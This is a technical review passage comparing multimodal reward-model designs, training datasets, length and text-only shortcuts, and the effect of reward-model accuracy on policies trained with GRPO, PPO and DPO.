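3. The caption-trained model wrote several explanations for each example. The team took the majority verdict as the label, discarded explanations that disagreed with it or had the wrong format, and kept the one in which the model was most confident. The model then learned to produce the caption and that explanation from the image itself.
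4. Finally, the model practised with GRPO on about 20,000 examples with real images and videos, 8,000 of them on image understanding.

The table gives unweighted means. For Multimodal RewardBench, the team averages four groups of categories instead of seven, so these scores aren't comparable with BaseReward's. The last column averages four tests, one on answers about videos and three on generated images and videos.

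| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Video and generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, 4B | 61.2 | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| Single-token generative, 4B | 60.5 | 69.3 | 70.1 |
| MSRL, 4B | 69.7 | 73.9 | 76.5 |
| Naive, 8B | 64.3 | 74.9 | 73.4 |
| Single-token generative, 8B | 66.6 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| MSRL, 8B | 75.9 | 80.5 | 80.7 |

The naive model leads on all three averages at 4 billion parameters, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, while the generative model leads on all three at 8 billion, by 0.9 to 2.3 points. A larger model may be better at comparing two responses in one pass, but gaps this small could also come from chance differences between training runs. The gaps vary more on individual tests, with the naive 4B model leading by 6.7 points on generated images and the generative 8B model leading by 6.1 on answers about videos.

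The naive model also leads on safety at both sizes, by 80.3% to 77.2% and by 88.6% to 84.3%. In BaseReward's comparison, it trailed the single-token model on safety by 32 points. A reward head therefore doesn't necessarily make a model less cautious about guessing, and the training pairs or something else in BaseReward's set-up must have contributed to that gap.

MSRL beats both baselines by a wide margin, and the team reports the same result at all four sizes from 1 to 14 billion parameters. But neither baseline had the 400,000 text pairs, the reasoning examples or GPT-5's captions. When the team removed the text stage from the 8B model, its macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench fell from 75.9% to 68.8%, which is 2.2 points above the generative baseline and 4.5 above the naive one. Removing any one of the later steps lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. Most of MSRL's advantage thus depends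 on the extra text data, which the team didn't give to a naive model.

MSRL's comparison with R1-Reward on Multimodal RewardBench also contains an error. MSRL lists R1-Reward at 80.0%, just below the 80.5% of MSRL 8B. It gives R1-Reward 58.8% for the general and reasoning categories, but the four scores in R1-Reward's own paper (77.5, 74.0, 83.1 and 79.6) average 78.6%. With that figure, R1-Reward's mean rises to 84.9%, 4.4 points above MSRL. However, MSRL leads R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench, 75.9% to 71.4%.

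### Omni-Reward: two designs, but not a matched test

Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-Reward*, built reward models for text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Their work, which appeared at ICLR 2026, includes a naive version trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and a generative version that reasons before its verdict. The naive version did better on both benchmarks where they tested the two, but it had more than 30 times as much data:

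| | Bradley-Terry version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | MiniCPM-o-2.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Training pairs | 317,000 | 10,000 |
| Training method | Supervised, two passes | GRPO, two passes |
| Omni-RewardBench, seven shared tasks, no ties | 74.5 | 69.7 |
| VL-RewardBench, macro | 78.7 | 73.7 |

Jin and colleagues created Omni-RewardBench, which has 3,725 response pairs labelled by people. Each pair has a written criterion, and the better response is the one that meets it. In one example, two poems describe a photograph of cats beside a shoe, and the criterion is whether the first stanza vividly describes the animals and their positions. A poem with a vague first stanza should lose even if it is better in other respects.

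Jin and colleagues report 73.7% for the Bradley-Terry version on this benchmark, averaged over nine tasks. The reasoning version can't process audio, so its average covers only seven. On those seven, the Bradley-Terry version averages 74.5%, 4.8 points higher than the reasoning version. It wins on six of them and loses on generated images.

Jin and colleagues also ran a version of the test that includes ties, but its scoring favours the naive design. A judge that answers in words must decide for itself when two responses are equal, and its prompt discourages ties. For a model that outputs scores, they counted a pair as tied when the scores were close enough, and chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on the test itself.

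On VL-RewardBench, the macro figures are again safer to rely on than the overall ones. Jin and colleagues report overall accuracies of 76.3% and 69.6%, but weighting their subset scores by the benchmark's original subset sizes gives about 83.7% and 79.6%. The Bradley-Terry version scored 94.2% on hallucination, probably helped by 83,000 training pairs from RLAIF-V, one of the benchmark's sources.

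The backbones also scored differently before reward-model training. When prompted as judges on the seven shared tasks, MiniCPM-o-2.6 scored 62.1% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 67.4%. The Bradley-Terry version gained about 12 points over its backbone, and the reasoning version gained about 2. The difference in gains could come from the design, the amount of data or both.

Jin and colleagues found that a naive model can follow a written criterion. They put the criterion in the model's instructions and trained on 69,000 pairs in which the preferred response depends on it. Without those pairs, accuracy over all nine tasks fell from 73.7% to 65.9%. With suitable training, then, a reward head can follow instructions, as models that judge in words can.

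The other concerns the reasoning version, which has the same backbone as R1-Reward. It was trained on a twentieth of the data, with no GPT-4o reasoning to imitate, yet its macro accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 73.7%, against R1-Reward's 71.4%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues needed a supervised cold start for stable training, but Jin and colleagues used GRPO, which is less prone to extreme advantages than Reinforce++. The need for a cold start may therefore come more from the algorithm than from the design.

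They also found that, among judges without special training, writing an explanation first helped the weaker models but did little for the stronger ones and sometimes made them slightly worse. When the same kind of judge scored each response separately instead of comparing two, accuracy fell by 18 to 29 points. Prompted judges often give round scores that tie, which probably explains part of the drop. A trained reward head rarely has that problem, so the result is a reason to avoid pointwise scores from an MLLM without special training, but only weak evidence against naive reward models.

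### How much does the design matter?

The next table subtracts the generative model's score from the naive model's in each study, so a positive number favours the naive design.

| Study and generative model | VL-RewardBench, macro | Multimodal RewardBench, mean |
|---|---|---|
| BaseReward, single token | +2.5 | −4.8 |
| MSRL 4B, single token | +0.7 | +1.9 |
| MSRL 8B, single token | −2.3 | −1.3 |
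| BaseReward, reasoning with reinforcement learning | +4.2 | −17.7 |
| R1-Reward paper, reasoning with reinforcement learning | −17.6 | Not reported |
| Omni-Reward, reasoning with reinforcement learning (not matched) | +5.0 | Not reported |

When both models learn only from preference labels, the choice between a reward head and a single-token verdict has little effect on VL-RewardBench scores, with the three differences averaging 0.3 points. What appear to be three runs of BaseReward's default set-up had a standard deviation of 1.9 points in overall accuracy, and two equally good models with that much variation would typically differ by about 2.7 points. On Multimodal RewardBench, the only gap larger than two points comes from safety, where MSRL found the opposite result.

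The evidence for reasoning with reinforcement learning is stronger on Multimodal RewardBench, where R1-Reward leads in every category. Even with safety and coding excluded, it averages 79.2%, compared with 71.9% for the naive model. However, R1-Reward also learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning and made five more passes over the hardest pairs. No study gave a naive model extra training on those pairs, so the training schedule may explain part of the seven-point difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because reasoning and reinforcement learning added 5.5 points in Song and colleagues' text-only experiment.

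The evidence on the critic-based design comes from one group, which used critiques from GPT-4o. The design lost to R1-Reward in both papers, and its one win over a naive model disappeared when that model was trained properly. The naive baseline's 20-point rise is larger than any gap between trained designs in BaseReward's two averages. A developer who sees one design beat another by ten points should therefore check how carefully the losing model was trained before changing designs.

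## Which training data matter, and can data close the gap between designs?

The choice of training data affected BaseReward's accuracy far more than the choice of reward head. Zhang and colleagues trained the same naive model, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separately on each of 11 preference datasets. These models scored between 35.9% and 78.7% on VL-RewardBench, while models with the seven different reward heads scored between 69.1% and 76.5%.

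### One dataset at a time

The table shows nine of the 11 datasets, with scores in percent.

| Training data | Type | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Published average | Each benchmark once | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Align | Multimodal | 120,000 | 46.0 | Unclear | 61.8 | 49.9 | Unclear | 60.3 |
| RLAIF-V | Multimodal | 83,000 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 65.1 | 70.3 | 67.1 |
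| MMPR | Multimodal | 2 million | 78.7 | 69.8 | 64.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 64.7 |
| R1-Reward data | Multimodal | 200,000 | 75.6 | 67.9 | 89.4 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| SHP | Text | 348,000 | 35.9 | 55.9 | 68.2 | 54.9 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Tulu-3 | Text | 65,000 | 55.1 | 70.1 | 78.8 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Olmo-2 | Text | 378,000 | 59.8 | 71.4 | 80.0 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 75.2 |
| WildChat, SWE-Arena and others | Text | 63,000 | 65.6 | 71.4 | 84.7 | 68.6 | 73.9 | 65.1 |
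| UltraFeedback-Hard | Text | 63,000 | 56.1 | 68.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 68.9 | 76.9 |

UltraFeedback-Hard, which contains no images, has a published average within 2.5 points of the best multimodal dataset's. But the published averages match neither the mean of the three accuracies nor the mean with Acc+ included. The gap widens to 8.7 points when each benchmark is counted once and the R1-Reward data's score on Multimodal RewardBench is taken as 67.9% instead of the doubtful 61.7%. Omni-Align's printed score on the same benchmark is identical to its Acc+ score and is probably a copying error. The broader finding still holds after the recalculation, since three of the text datasets score about as well as RLAIF-V and MMPR or better.

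Dataset size predicts very little about a reward model's performance here. SHP is one of the largest text datasets, but the model trained on it was worse at judging images than those trained on the other text datasets. Training on 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V worked about as well as training on two million from MMPR. UltraFeedback-Hard contains about a fifth of the pairs in a set of 300,000, chosen for having the largest differences in score. It nearly matched the full set on multimodal benchmarks (71.5 against 71.7 on the published average) and beat it on text.

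Training on some datasets improves one skill but not others. Training on RLAIF-V or MMPR raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs above 90%, but the models trained on them scored 49.2% and 49.8% on Multimodal RewardBench's general preference pairs, no better than guessing. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 current pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, which partly explains that dataset's strong result.

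### What text-only pairs teach a judge of images

Text pairs can teach the language model what makes an answer good, and the pretrained vision encoder and projector let it apply this to answers about images. Zhang and colleagues think the benefit of text data comes mainly from the safety and mathematics examples.

With the same design and backbone, safety accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench was 38.2% with the R1-Reward data, 94.7% with the text-only Tulu-3 data and 97.7% with the multimodal MMPR data. Text is therefore not the only kind of data that can produce a high safety score. There is some independent evidence that text can work, since Zang and colleagues list only text datasets for safety and their model, IXC-2.5-Reward, scores 89.9% on the same image-based questions.

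Without the safety pairs, the R1-Reward data score 71.5% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 67.1 to 70.1% for the four text datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed by category. Safety therefore explains why text data seemed to beat the R1-Reward data there. MMPR scores only 64.8% without those pairs, so text pairs must also teach something else.

Mathematics is a weaker explanation, because the text-trained models scored 72.8 to 76.7% on it, above the untrained backbone's 65.9% but below the 79.0% reached with the R1-Reward data. On hallucination, where the judge most needs the image, the best text dataset gave 62.6%. Some of these gains may come from pairs that a judge can rank by wording alone, which Zhang and colleagues could have checked by testing the text-trained models with the images removed.

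Text pairs can help generative models too. *MSRL* scaled up reinforcement learning on text to improve multimodal judging without collecting more multimodal data. Jin and colleagues used about 74,000 text pairs in their mixture of 317,000.

Multimodal training data help less on text tasks than text data help on multimodal ones. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four text datasets, then on those four plus three multimodal ones, and the added data did not improve its scores on two text benchmarks. Two language models without vision, trained on the same text datasets, did better than both versions. Zhang and colleagues recommend using a separate reward model for text-only prompts and having the training system choose between the two reward models according to the input.

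This evidence doesn't fully support their claim that language models are inherently better at judging text. One of the two language models was from the newer Qwen3 family. Among models that process images, InternVL3-8B judged text much better than Qwen2.5-VL-7B when both learned from the same seven datasets. Multimodal pairs can also be useful for text. The R1-Reward data gave a text average of 71.2%, equal to Tulu-3 and above SHP.

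### Length as a shortcut

Reward models often learn from preference data to favour responses of a particular length. In the datasets that Li, Wen and colleagues examined, the chosen response was the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, but only 31.5% of POVID pairs. A model could therefore learn to prefer longer answers if trained on RLHF-V or VLFeedback, and shorter ones if trained on POVID.

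For IXC-2.5-Reward, Zang and colleagues removed pairs in which the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one. They then trained the same policy with and without this filter:

| Reward model | Average response, tokens | WildVision | MIA-Bench | MM-MT-Bench | MM-Vet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the length filter | 274 | 74.6 | 84.0 | 5.70 | 54.8 |
| Without it | 361 | 76.2 | 87.0 | 5.86 | 56.6 |

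The unfiltered version produced responses that were 32% longer and scored higher on every test. Zang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the tests' AI judges, which tend to favour longer answers. They kept the filter because they considered shorter answers better for users. That is reasonable, but they didn't ask users, and some of the longer answers may have been more helpful. A test with human judges, or one that compares answers of equal length, would separate the two explanations.

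A reward model's preference for shorter or longer responses can also distort its benchmark results. On the safety category of Multimodal RewardBench, Li, Fan and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model got 99.8%, while their 8-billion-parameter model got 18.7%. The smaller model gave lower scores to longer responses (a correlation of −0.57), and the larger one gave them higher scores (+0.44). The right answer in these pairs is always "unclear", so a model that prefers short answers probably appears cautious. The jump from 38.2% to 97.7% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment may partly have the same cause, but they don't report how their models' scores vary with length.

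### Judging without looking at the image

Length is the most visible shortcut, but reward models can use others. Li, Wen and colleagues balanced their test sets so that the chosen and rejected responses were the longer one equally often, and reward models trained without images lost only a little accuracy. Subtler clues in the wording remained. In POVID, for example, the inserted hallucinations often describe things the question didn't ask about, so a model can learn to reject any response with irrelevant description.

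The naive models were built on InternVL2-8B with a linear head. The one trained on POVID ranked 100% of POVID's own test pairs correctly, but its lowest accuracy on another dataset was 47.8%. A second model, trained on the same data without images, was used to test how much a model with images still relied on wording. On test pairs from other datasets, the model with images was on average 39.5 percentage points more accurate where the text-only model was right than where it was wrong. Some of this difference would arise anyway, because a few pairs are hard for every model, but 39.5 points is too large for that to be the main reason.

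Their remedy trains the two models side by side and gives more weight to pairs that the text-only model finds difficult:

weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + loss with image)

weighted loss = weight × loss with image

Suppose the model with images has a loss of 0.20 on a pair. If the text-only model ranks the pair wrongly and has a loss of 1.70, the weight is 1.70 / (1.70 + 0.20) = 0.89. If the text-only model also has a loss of 0.20, the weight is 0.50. Training therefore concentrates on pairs whose wording is misleading. The method treats the weight as a constant when it updates the model, so the model can't lower its loss by changing the weight. After training, the developer discards the text-only model, so scoring takes no more compute than before.

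The method raised average accuracy on pairs from other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on pairs from the training dataset from 91.4% to 90.2%. It gained 6.4 points in a model with 2 billion parameters and 6.8 points in one with 4 billion. In best-of-64 selection, it improved results on all three test sets, whichever dataset the reward model was trained on. On LLaVA-Bench, selection with the ordinary POVID-trained model lowered the score from 73.3 to 69.6. With the new weights, the score was 73.8.

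The formula can give useful pairs too little weight. A pair gets a weight of only 0.11 if its wording favours the right response (a loss of 0.20) but the model with images gets it badly wrong (a loss of 1.70). The method also can't create visual evidence that the dataset lacks.

Policies can learn to neglect images too. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes policies trained with rule-based rewards but no images. When tested with images, they achieved about half of the usual gain at 3 billion parameters and nearly four fifths at 7 billion. *MJ1* (2026) proposes making generative judges write down their visual observations before comparing responses, which improved accuracy even without training.

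### Building less biased preference pairs

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts while constructing the data. Their model, DT2IT-MRM (April 2026), is a naive reward model with a linear head. They built its single-image pairs in five steps:

1. They collected prompts that already had reference answers.
2. For each prompt, they picked one of six MLLMs at random to write all the candidate responses, so that chosen and rejected responses would share a style.
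3. GPT-5.2 read the candidates together, along with the reference answer, and scored them on six aspects such as accuracy and helpfulness.
4. If every candidate scored badly, a stronger model wrote a better one using the reference answer. If every candidate scored well, the original model wrote a worse one from a noisy version of the image.
5. GPT-5.2 scored each response again on its own. They kept a pair only if both rounds of scoring agreed on the better response.

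This produced 337,000 pairs. To compare them with public data, the team trained models on samples of equal size:

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF | 50,000 | 51.2 | 75.7 | 94.7 |
| New pairs | 50,000 | 75.9 | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 77.9 | 71.9 | 72.4 |
| New pairs | 83,000 | 76.3 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 63.4 | 74.9 | 81.8 |
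| New pairs | 317,000 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 |
| MMPR | 337,000 | 70.9 | 64.4 | 73.5 |
| New pairs | 337,000 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 81.2 |

Training on the new pairs gives good results on all three benchmarks, while each public dataset has at least one weak result. MM-RLHF does best on its own benchmark and is close to chance on VL-RewardBench. Using almost seven times as many of the new pairs raised accuracy by only 1.8 points on VL-RewardBench and 0.8 on Multimodal RewardBench.

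It is harder to say that removing bias caused the improvement, partly because GPT-5.2 with a reference answer is a better labeller than the models that labelled most of the older data. The ablation covers the last three steps, and the fourth and fifth each added roughly one to two points on every benchmark. It doesn't cover the second step, which was supposed to remove the differences in style.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also made 133,000 pairs from human comparisons of generated images. Each example shows the reward model both images and asks which is better, and the two responses give opposite answers. Jin and colleagues had used such data differently, with the image as input and its text prompt as the "response". With 50,000 examples, the newer format raised accuracy by 10 to 12 points on each benchmark, from a baseline close to chance.

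Adding about 472,000 uncleaned public pairs to the team's own 470,000 lowered accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench from 79.3% to 74.2%, and overall accuracy across the three benchmarks from 79.4% to 75.5%. The team therefore had several reward models vote on each public pair and reversed the labels that the vote contradicted most strongly. They kept the pairs on which their own model agreed with the label and sent the rest to a panel of MLLMs, which judged each pair in both orders. Training on the cleaned data raised overall accuracy to 80.5%, with almost as many pairs as before. This method risks confirming their model's mistakes, because pairs on which it agrees with a wrong label never reach the panel.

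### Training without preference labels

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026), Li, Fan and colleagues used no preference labels. They took human-written captions from the web and altered them automatically, using the original as the chosen response and the altered caption as the rejected one. For example, if a caption mentions horses next to a red fence, the altered version makes the fence blue and changes nothing else. Other edits shuffle sentences, add the end of another caption or substitute the caption of a different image. One processor core can make 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

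The linear head, the only part they trained, has 2,048 parameters in the 2-billion-parameter version. Each training step compares every original caption in a batch of eight with every altered caption in the batch:

loss = average of −log sigmoid(0.1 × (r(original i) − r(altered j))) over all i and j

The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench and 73.3% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 65.8% and 72.8% for GPT-4o. The method still relies on some human preferences, because the team used labelled benchmark pairs to choose which layer feeds the head.

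The edits work because they keep nearly everything else constant. With captions from different images as the only rejected responses, a fully trained model reached 99% accuracy in training but scored slightly below the untrained backbone on Multimodal RewardBench. The team also trained a head to prefer human captions to model-written ones for the same images. That head scored 36%, well below chance, because the two kinds of caption differ in length and style as well as accuracy.

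With 15,000 training pairs each, reward heads on a frozen language model scored 3 to 4 points higher on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench when trained on altered captions than when trained on RLAIF-V. The captions are longer, though, so those heads were also trained on more than twice as many tokens. Training the whole language model on the RLAIF-V pairs raised the score on those categories to 61.3%, compared with 58.4% for the caption-trained head.

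The method also teaches the model more about accuracy than about what people prefer. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 81.0% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs but 47.5% on its general ones. An altered caption shows the model that "a blue fence" is wrong when the fence in the picture is red, but not whether people prefer brief or detailed answers.

### Can better data close the gap?

Zhang and colleagues compared the three designs and suggested that the naive model trailed R1-Reward on safety and coding because it lacked suitable data. To train their final model, BaseReward, they combined seven datasets into 2.8 million pairs, about 70% of them from MMPR. BaseReward beat R1-Reward by 10.2 points on VL-RewardBench and 11.2 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, but on Multimodal RewardBench it scored 72.8% to R1-Reward's 82.2%.

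The next table breaks down the Multimodal RewardBench results in percent. It adds the version of DT2IT-MRM that shares BaseReward's backbone and a second set of scores for R1-Reward from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' own tests.

| | Naive, 200,000 pairs | BaseReward, 2.8 million | DT2IT-MRM, 929,000 | R1-Reward, published | R1-Reward, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (bias) | 42.9 | 81.5 | 96.9 | 99.6 | 80.9 |
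| Coding | 49.3 | 50.3 | 52.9 | 79.6 | 27.5 |
| Mathematics | 78.5 | 82.7 | 84.4 | 83.1 | 57.2 |
| Knowledge | 69.5 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 74.9 | 43.0 |
| General correctness | 65.1 | 65.7 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 47.0 |
| General preference | 62.1 | 65.0 | 68.5 | 74.0 | 45.0 |
| Visual question answering | 84.3 | 85.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 64.3 |
| All pairs | 67.3 | 72.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 53.0 |
| All pairs except coding | 69.8 | 76.0 | 81.2 | 82.6 | 56.5 |

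Comparison with R1-Reward's published scores supports the safety half of the conjecture. Changing only the training data raised a naive model's safety score from 42.9% to 96.9%, although the questions in that category reward a preference for short answers. Outside coding, R1-Reward's lead shrank from 12.8 points to 6.6 with BaseReward's data and to 1.4 with DT2IT-MRM's. DT2IT-MRM has the simplest possible head and a third as much data as BaseReward, so the type of data must account for most of the second improvement. However, nobody has trained a generative model on DT2IT-MRM's 929,000 pairs, and it might improve as well.

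The coding half of the explanation remains untested. BaseReward gained one point on coding, and both teams blame a lack of coding pairs in their training data. BaseReward's text data did include some from SWE-Arena, whose name refers to software engineering, but not enough to help. Skywork-VL Reward, another naive model, scored 62.0% on coding when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested it, so naive models can beat chance on coding. Coding accounts for 3.6 of the 9.4 points between BaseReward and R1-Reward, so missing coding data couldn't explain the whole gap.

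The size of the gap is in dispute. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that R1-Reward's original evaluation always placed the better response first, so any tendency to favour the first response would have raised its scores. They also found that the code for extracting verdicts was unreliable. In their tests, the released model scored 53.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, 50.8% on VL-RewardBench and 47.7% on MM-RLHF-RewardBench.

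Those figures probably understate R1-Reward's ability. Many of its outputs got stuck in repetitive loops and gave no usable verdict, which would explain a coding score far below chance. Yang and colleagues got 58.8% from R1-Reward on their own image benchmark, where guessing among four responses would score 25%. But R1-Reward's published scores were the main evidence that reasoning with reinforcement learning beats a reward head, and they are no longer safe to rely on. BaseReward's scores are also hard to rely on, because its developers haven't released the model and part of its training data is unavailable. However, DT2IT-MRM scored 82.5% on VL-RewardBench with the same backbone, which makes BaseReward's 82.2% plausible.

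## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better-aligned model?

A more accurate reward model usually produces a better-aligned model, but the improvement is much smaller than benchmark scores suggest. BaseReward beats R1-Reward by 10 points on VL-RewardBench, yet policies trained with the two differ by less than one point on average. In another experiment, a judge trained on 113,000 examples improved a policy only slightly more than a judge with no special training. The starting policy, the use of known answers and the source of the preference pairs may matter more than the last few points of accuracy.

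### BaseReward and R1-Reward as training signals

Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B for one pass through the data, with eight responses to each prompt and a batch size of 256. The prompts came from V* (fine visual detail), arXivQA (scientific charts) and ThinkLite-VL (reasoning). All had known answers, so the team could also test a rule-based reward, which is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. They trained a fourth policy with a hybrid of BaseReward and the rule.

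| Test | Before training | R1-Reward | Rule-based | BaseReward | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 43.1 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 45.4 | 47.5 |
| MMBench | 77.7 | 78.1 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| MMStar | 54.7 | 55.7 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MME-RealWorld, perception | 45.2 | 45.5 | 45.7 | 46.4 | 48.3 |
| MME-RealWorld, reasoning | 36.9 | 38.1 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 39.4 |
| V* | 74.9 | 74.9 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
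| LLaVA-in-the-Wild | 82.3 | 82.7 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| WildVision | 48.4 | 51.4 | 46.4 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| MathVista | 61.8 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 60.9 | 64.3 |
| Mean of the nine | 58.3 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 61.0 |

R1-Reward is slightly ahead of BaseReward on MMBench and MathVista, and BaseReward leads on the other seven scores by 0.5 to 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that BaseReward is superior on all the benchmarks. Both reward models made the policy slightly worse at MathVista.

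These margins are small for an experiment with one training run per reward. V* has 191 questions, so BaseReward's one-point lead is two questions. WildVision has 500 prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 2.2 points, almost as much as BaseReward's lead of 2.6. If the two reward models were equally good and the nine scores were independent, BaseReward would lead on at least seven of them about 9% of the time.

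The two reward benchmarks rank the models differently. BaseReward scores 10.2 points higher than R1-Reward on VL-RewardBench, but R1-Reward's published score is 9.4 points higher on Multimodal RewardBench. The policies trained with these reward models weakly support the VL-RewardBench ranking. However, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues found that the released R1-Reward often gave no usable verdict, and the same fault during GRPO would have added noise to its rewards.

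The experiment also compares two finished reward models, one trained on 2.8 million preference pairs and the other on 200,000, so it can't show that a naive reward model trains better policies than a generative one. It includes no critic-based model. The stronger practical argument for BaseReward is that it doesn't need to write comparisons, while R1-Reward writes 56 per prompt.

### Combining a reward model with known answers

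The rule-based reward did better than BaseReward on hallucination and MathVista, where questions tend to have one right answer. But it lowered both conversation scores, LLaVA-in-the-Wild and WildVision, by two points. An exact match tests only the answer, so the rest of the response can get worse without reducing the reward.

The hybrid reward uses the rule first and BaseReward second:

reward = 1, if the response matches the known answer

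reward = sigmoid(BaseReward score), if it does not

The hybrid has the best score, or shares it, on every test except V*, where it trails BaseReward used alone by one question. Its mean gain over the starting model is 2.7 points, compared with 1.6 for BaseReward and 0.1 for the rule. One likely reason is that the hybrid lets the model learn from hard prompts. If all eight responses are wrong, the rule gives them all zero and GRPO has no training signal, but the hybrid still ranks them. The hybrid can also give partial credit to a correct response whose wording doesn't match the stored answer.

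The formula has a weakness, though. A wrong answer with a BaseReward score of 3 still earns 0.95. Suppose a group contains one right answer and three wrong ones with scores of 3, 0 and −3:

| Response | Hybrid reward | Advantage with the hybrid | Advantage with the rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.73 |
| Wrong, score 3 | 0.95 | 0.85 | −0.58 |
| Wrong, score 0 | 0.50 | −0.32 | −0.58 |
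| Wrong, score −3 | 0.05 | −1.49 | −0.58 |

GRPO would reinforce the most attractive wrong answer almost as strongly as the right one. How often this happens depends on the absolute level of BaseReward's scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine. Adding 3 to every score would not change BaseReward's accuracy, but it would raise the reward for a wrong answer with a score of 0 from 0.50 to 0.95.

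A developer could reduce the problem by multiplying the sigmoid by 0.5, so that a wrong answer gets at most half the reward for a right one. Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this. They also didn't combine the rule with R1-Reward, so another reward model might work just as well in the hybrid.

### A large gain from a less accurate reward model

IXC-2.5-Reward scores 65.8% on VL-RewardBench, 16 points below BaseReward. But Zang and colleagues obtained a much larger improvement in conversation when they used IXC-2.5-Reward to train InternLM-XComposer2.5 with PPO.

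| Test | Type | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildVision | Conversation | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| MIA-Bench | Following instructions | 80.4 | 84.0 |
| MM-MT-Bench | Conversation over several turns | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| MM-Vet v2 | Mixed open-ended tasks | 45.8 | 54.8 |
| MMBench | Knowledge | 79.4 | 79.0 |
| MMMU | Knowledge | 42.9 | 44.1 |
| MMStar | Knowledge | 59.9 | 59.6 |
| MathVista | Mathematics | 63.7 | 63.4 |
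| TextVQA | Reading text in images | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| ChartQA | Reading charts | 82.2 | 80.5 |

The policy improved at conversation and instruction following, which Zang and colleagues targeted with most of their prompts. They added documents, mathematics and videos to prevent losses elsewhere. Knowledge scores stayed nearly flat, which is reassuring because training towards human preferences can damage other skills. AI judges grade the first four tests in the table, so the large gains also depend on how those judges score answers. The other tests compare short answers with a key.

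The WildVision gains of 37.1 points with IXC-2.5-Reward and 5.6 with BaseReward don't establish which is the better training signal, because the two experiments used different starting policies, prompts and algorithms, and InternLM-XComposer2.5 had more room to improve. Even WildVision scores for the same model vary between papers. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Xiong and colleagues list a score of 54.0, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues list a rating of 50.4 and a win rate of 15.2%.

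Zang and colleagues show that a naive reward model of moderate accuracy can greatly improve a policy's conversational ability. They didn't train a policy with a competing reward model, so their result doesn't show how much a more accurate one would have added.

### Changing only the judge

Xiong and colleagues ran a better test of that question with LLaVA-Critic. They kept the policy, prompts and algorithm the same and changed the model that ranked the responses. Each of three rounds had four steps:

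1. The policy, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, wrote five responses to each prompt.
2. The judge compared them in all 20 ordered pairs and scored the second response in each pair relative to the first.
3. For each response, Xiong and colleagues added up its own relative scores and subtracted the scores that other responses received when compared with it.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest totals became the chosen and rejected responses for DPO.

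The table gives each judge's accuracy on human comparisons from the WildVision Arena, excluding ties, and the policy's scores after the last round.

| Source of the rankings | Judge accuracy | WildVision | LLaVA-in-the-Wild | LiveBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 54.0 | 90.7 | 77.1 | 3.19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, no judge training | 64.0% | 66.6 | 98.6 | 84.0 | 3.79 |
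| LLaVA-Critic, 53,000 samples | 69.2% | 67.2 | 98.1 | 85.1 | 3.85 |
| LLaVA-Critic, 113,000 samples | 72.2% | 67.3 | 100.3 | 84.5 | 3.91 |
| LLaVA-RLHF reward model | Not reported | 64.1 | 97.5 | 83.1 | 4.01 |

Training the judge raised its accuracy by 8.2 points but the policy's WildVision score by only 0.7. The untrained judge, a copy of the starting policy, had already produced 12.6 of the 13.3 points gained on WildVision and 7.9 of the 9.6 gained on LLaVA-in-the-Wild.

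The selection procedure may explain why accuracy mattered so little. Each response takes part in eight comparisons, so some of the judge's random errors cancel out. DPO then uses only the best and worst of five responses, which are easier to tell apart than two chosen at random. DPO on almost any pairs might also have produced some of the gain. A run with randomly ranked pairs would have tested this, but Xiong and colleagues don't report one.

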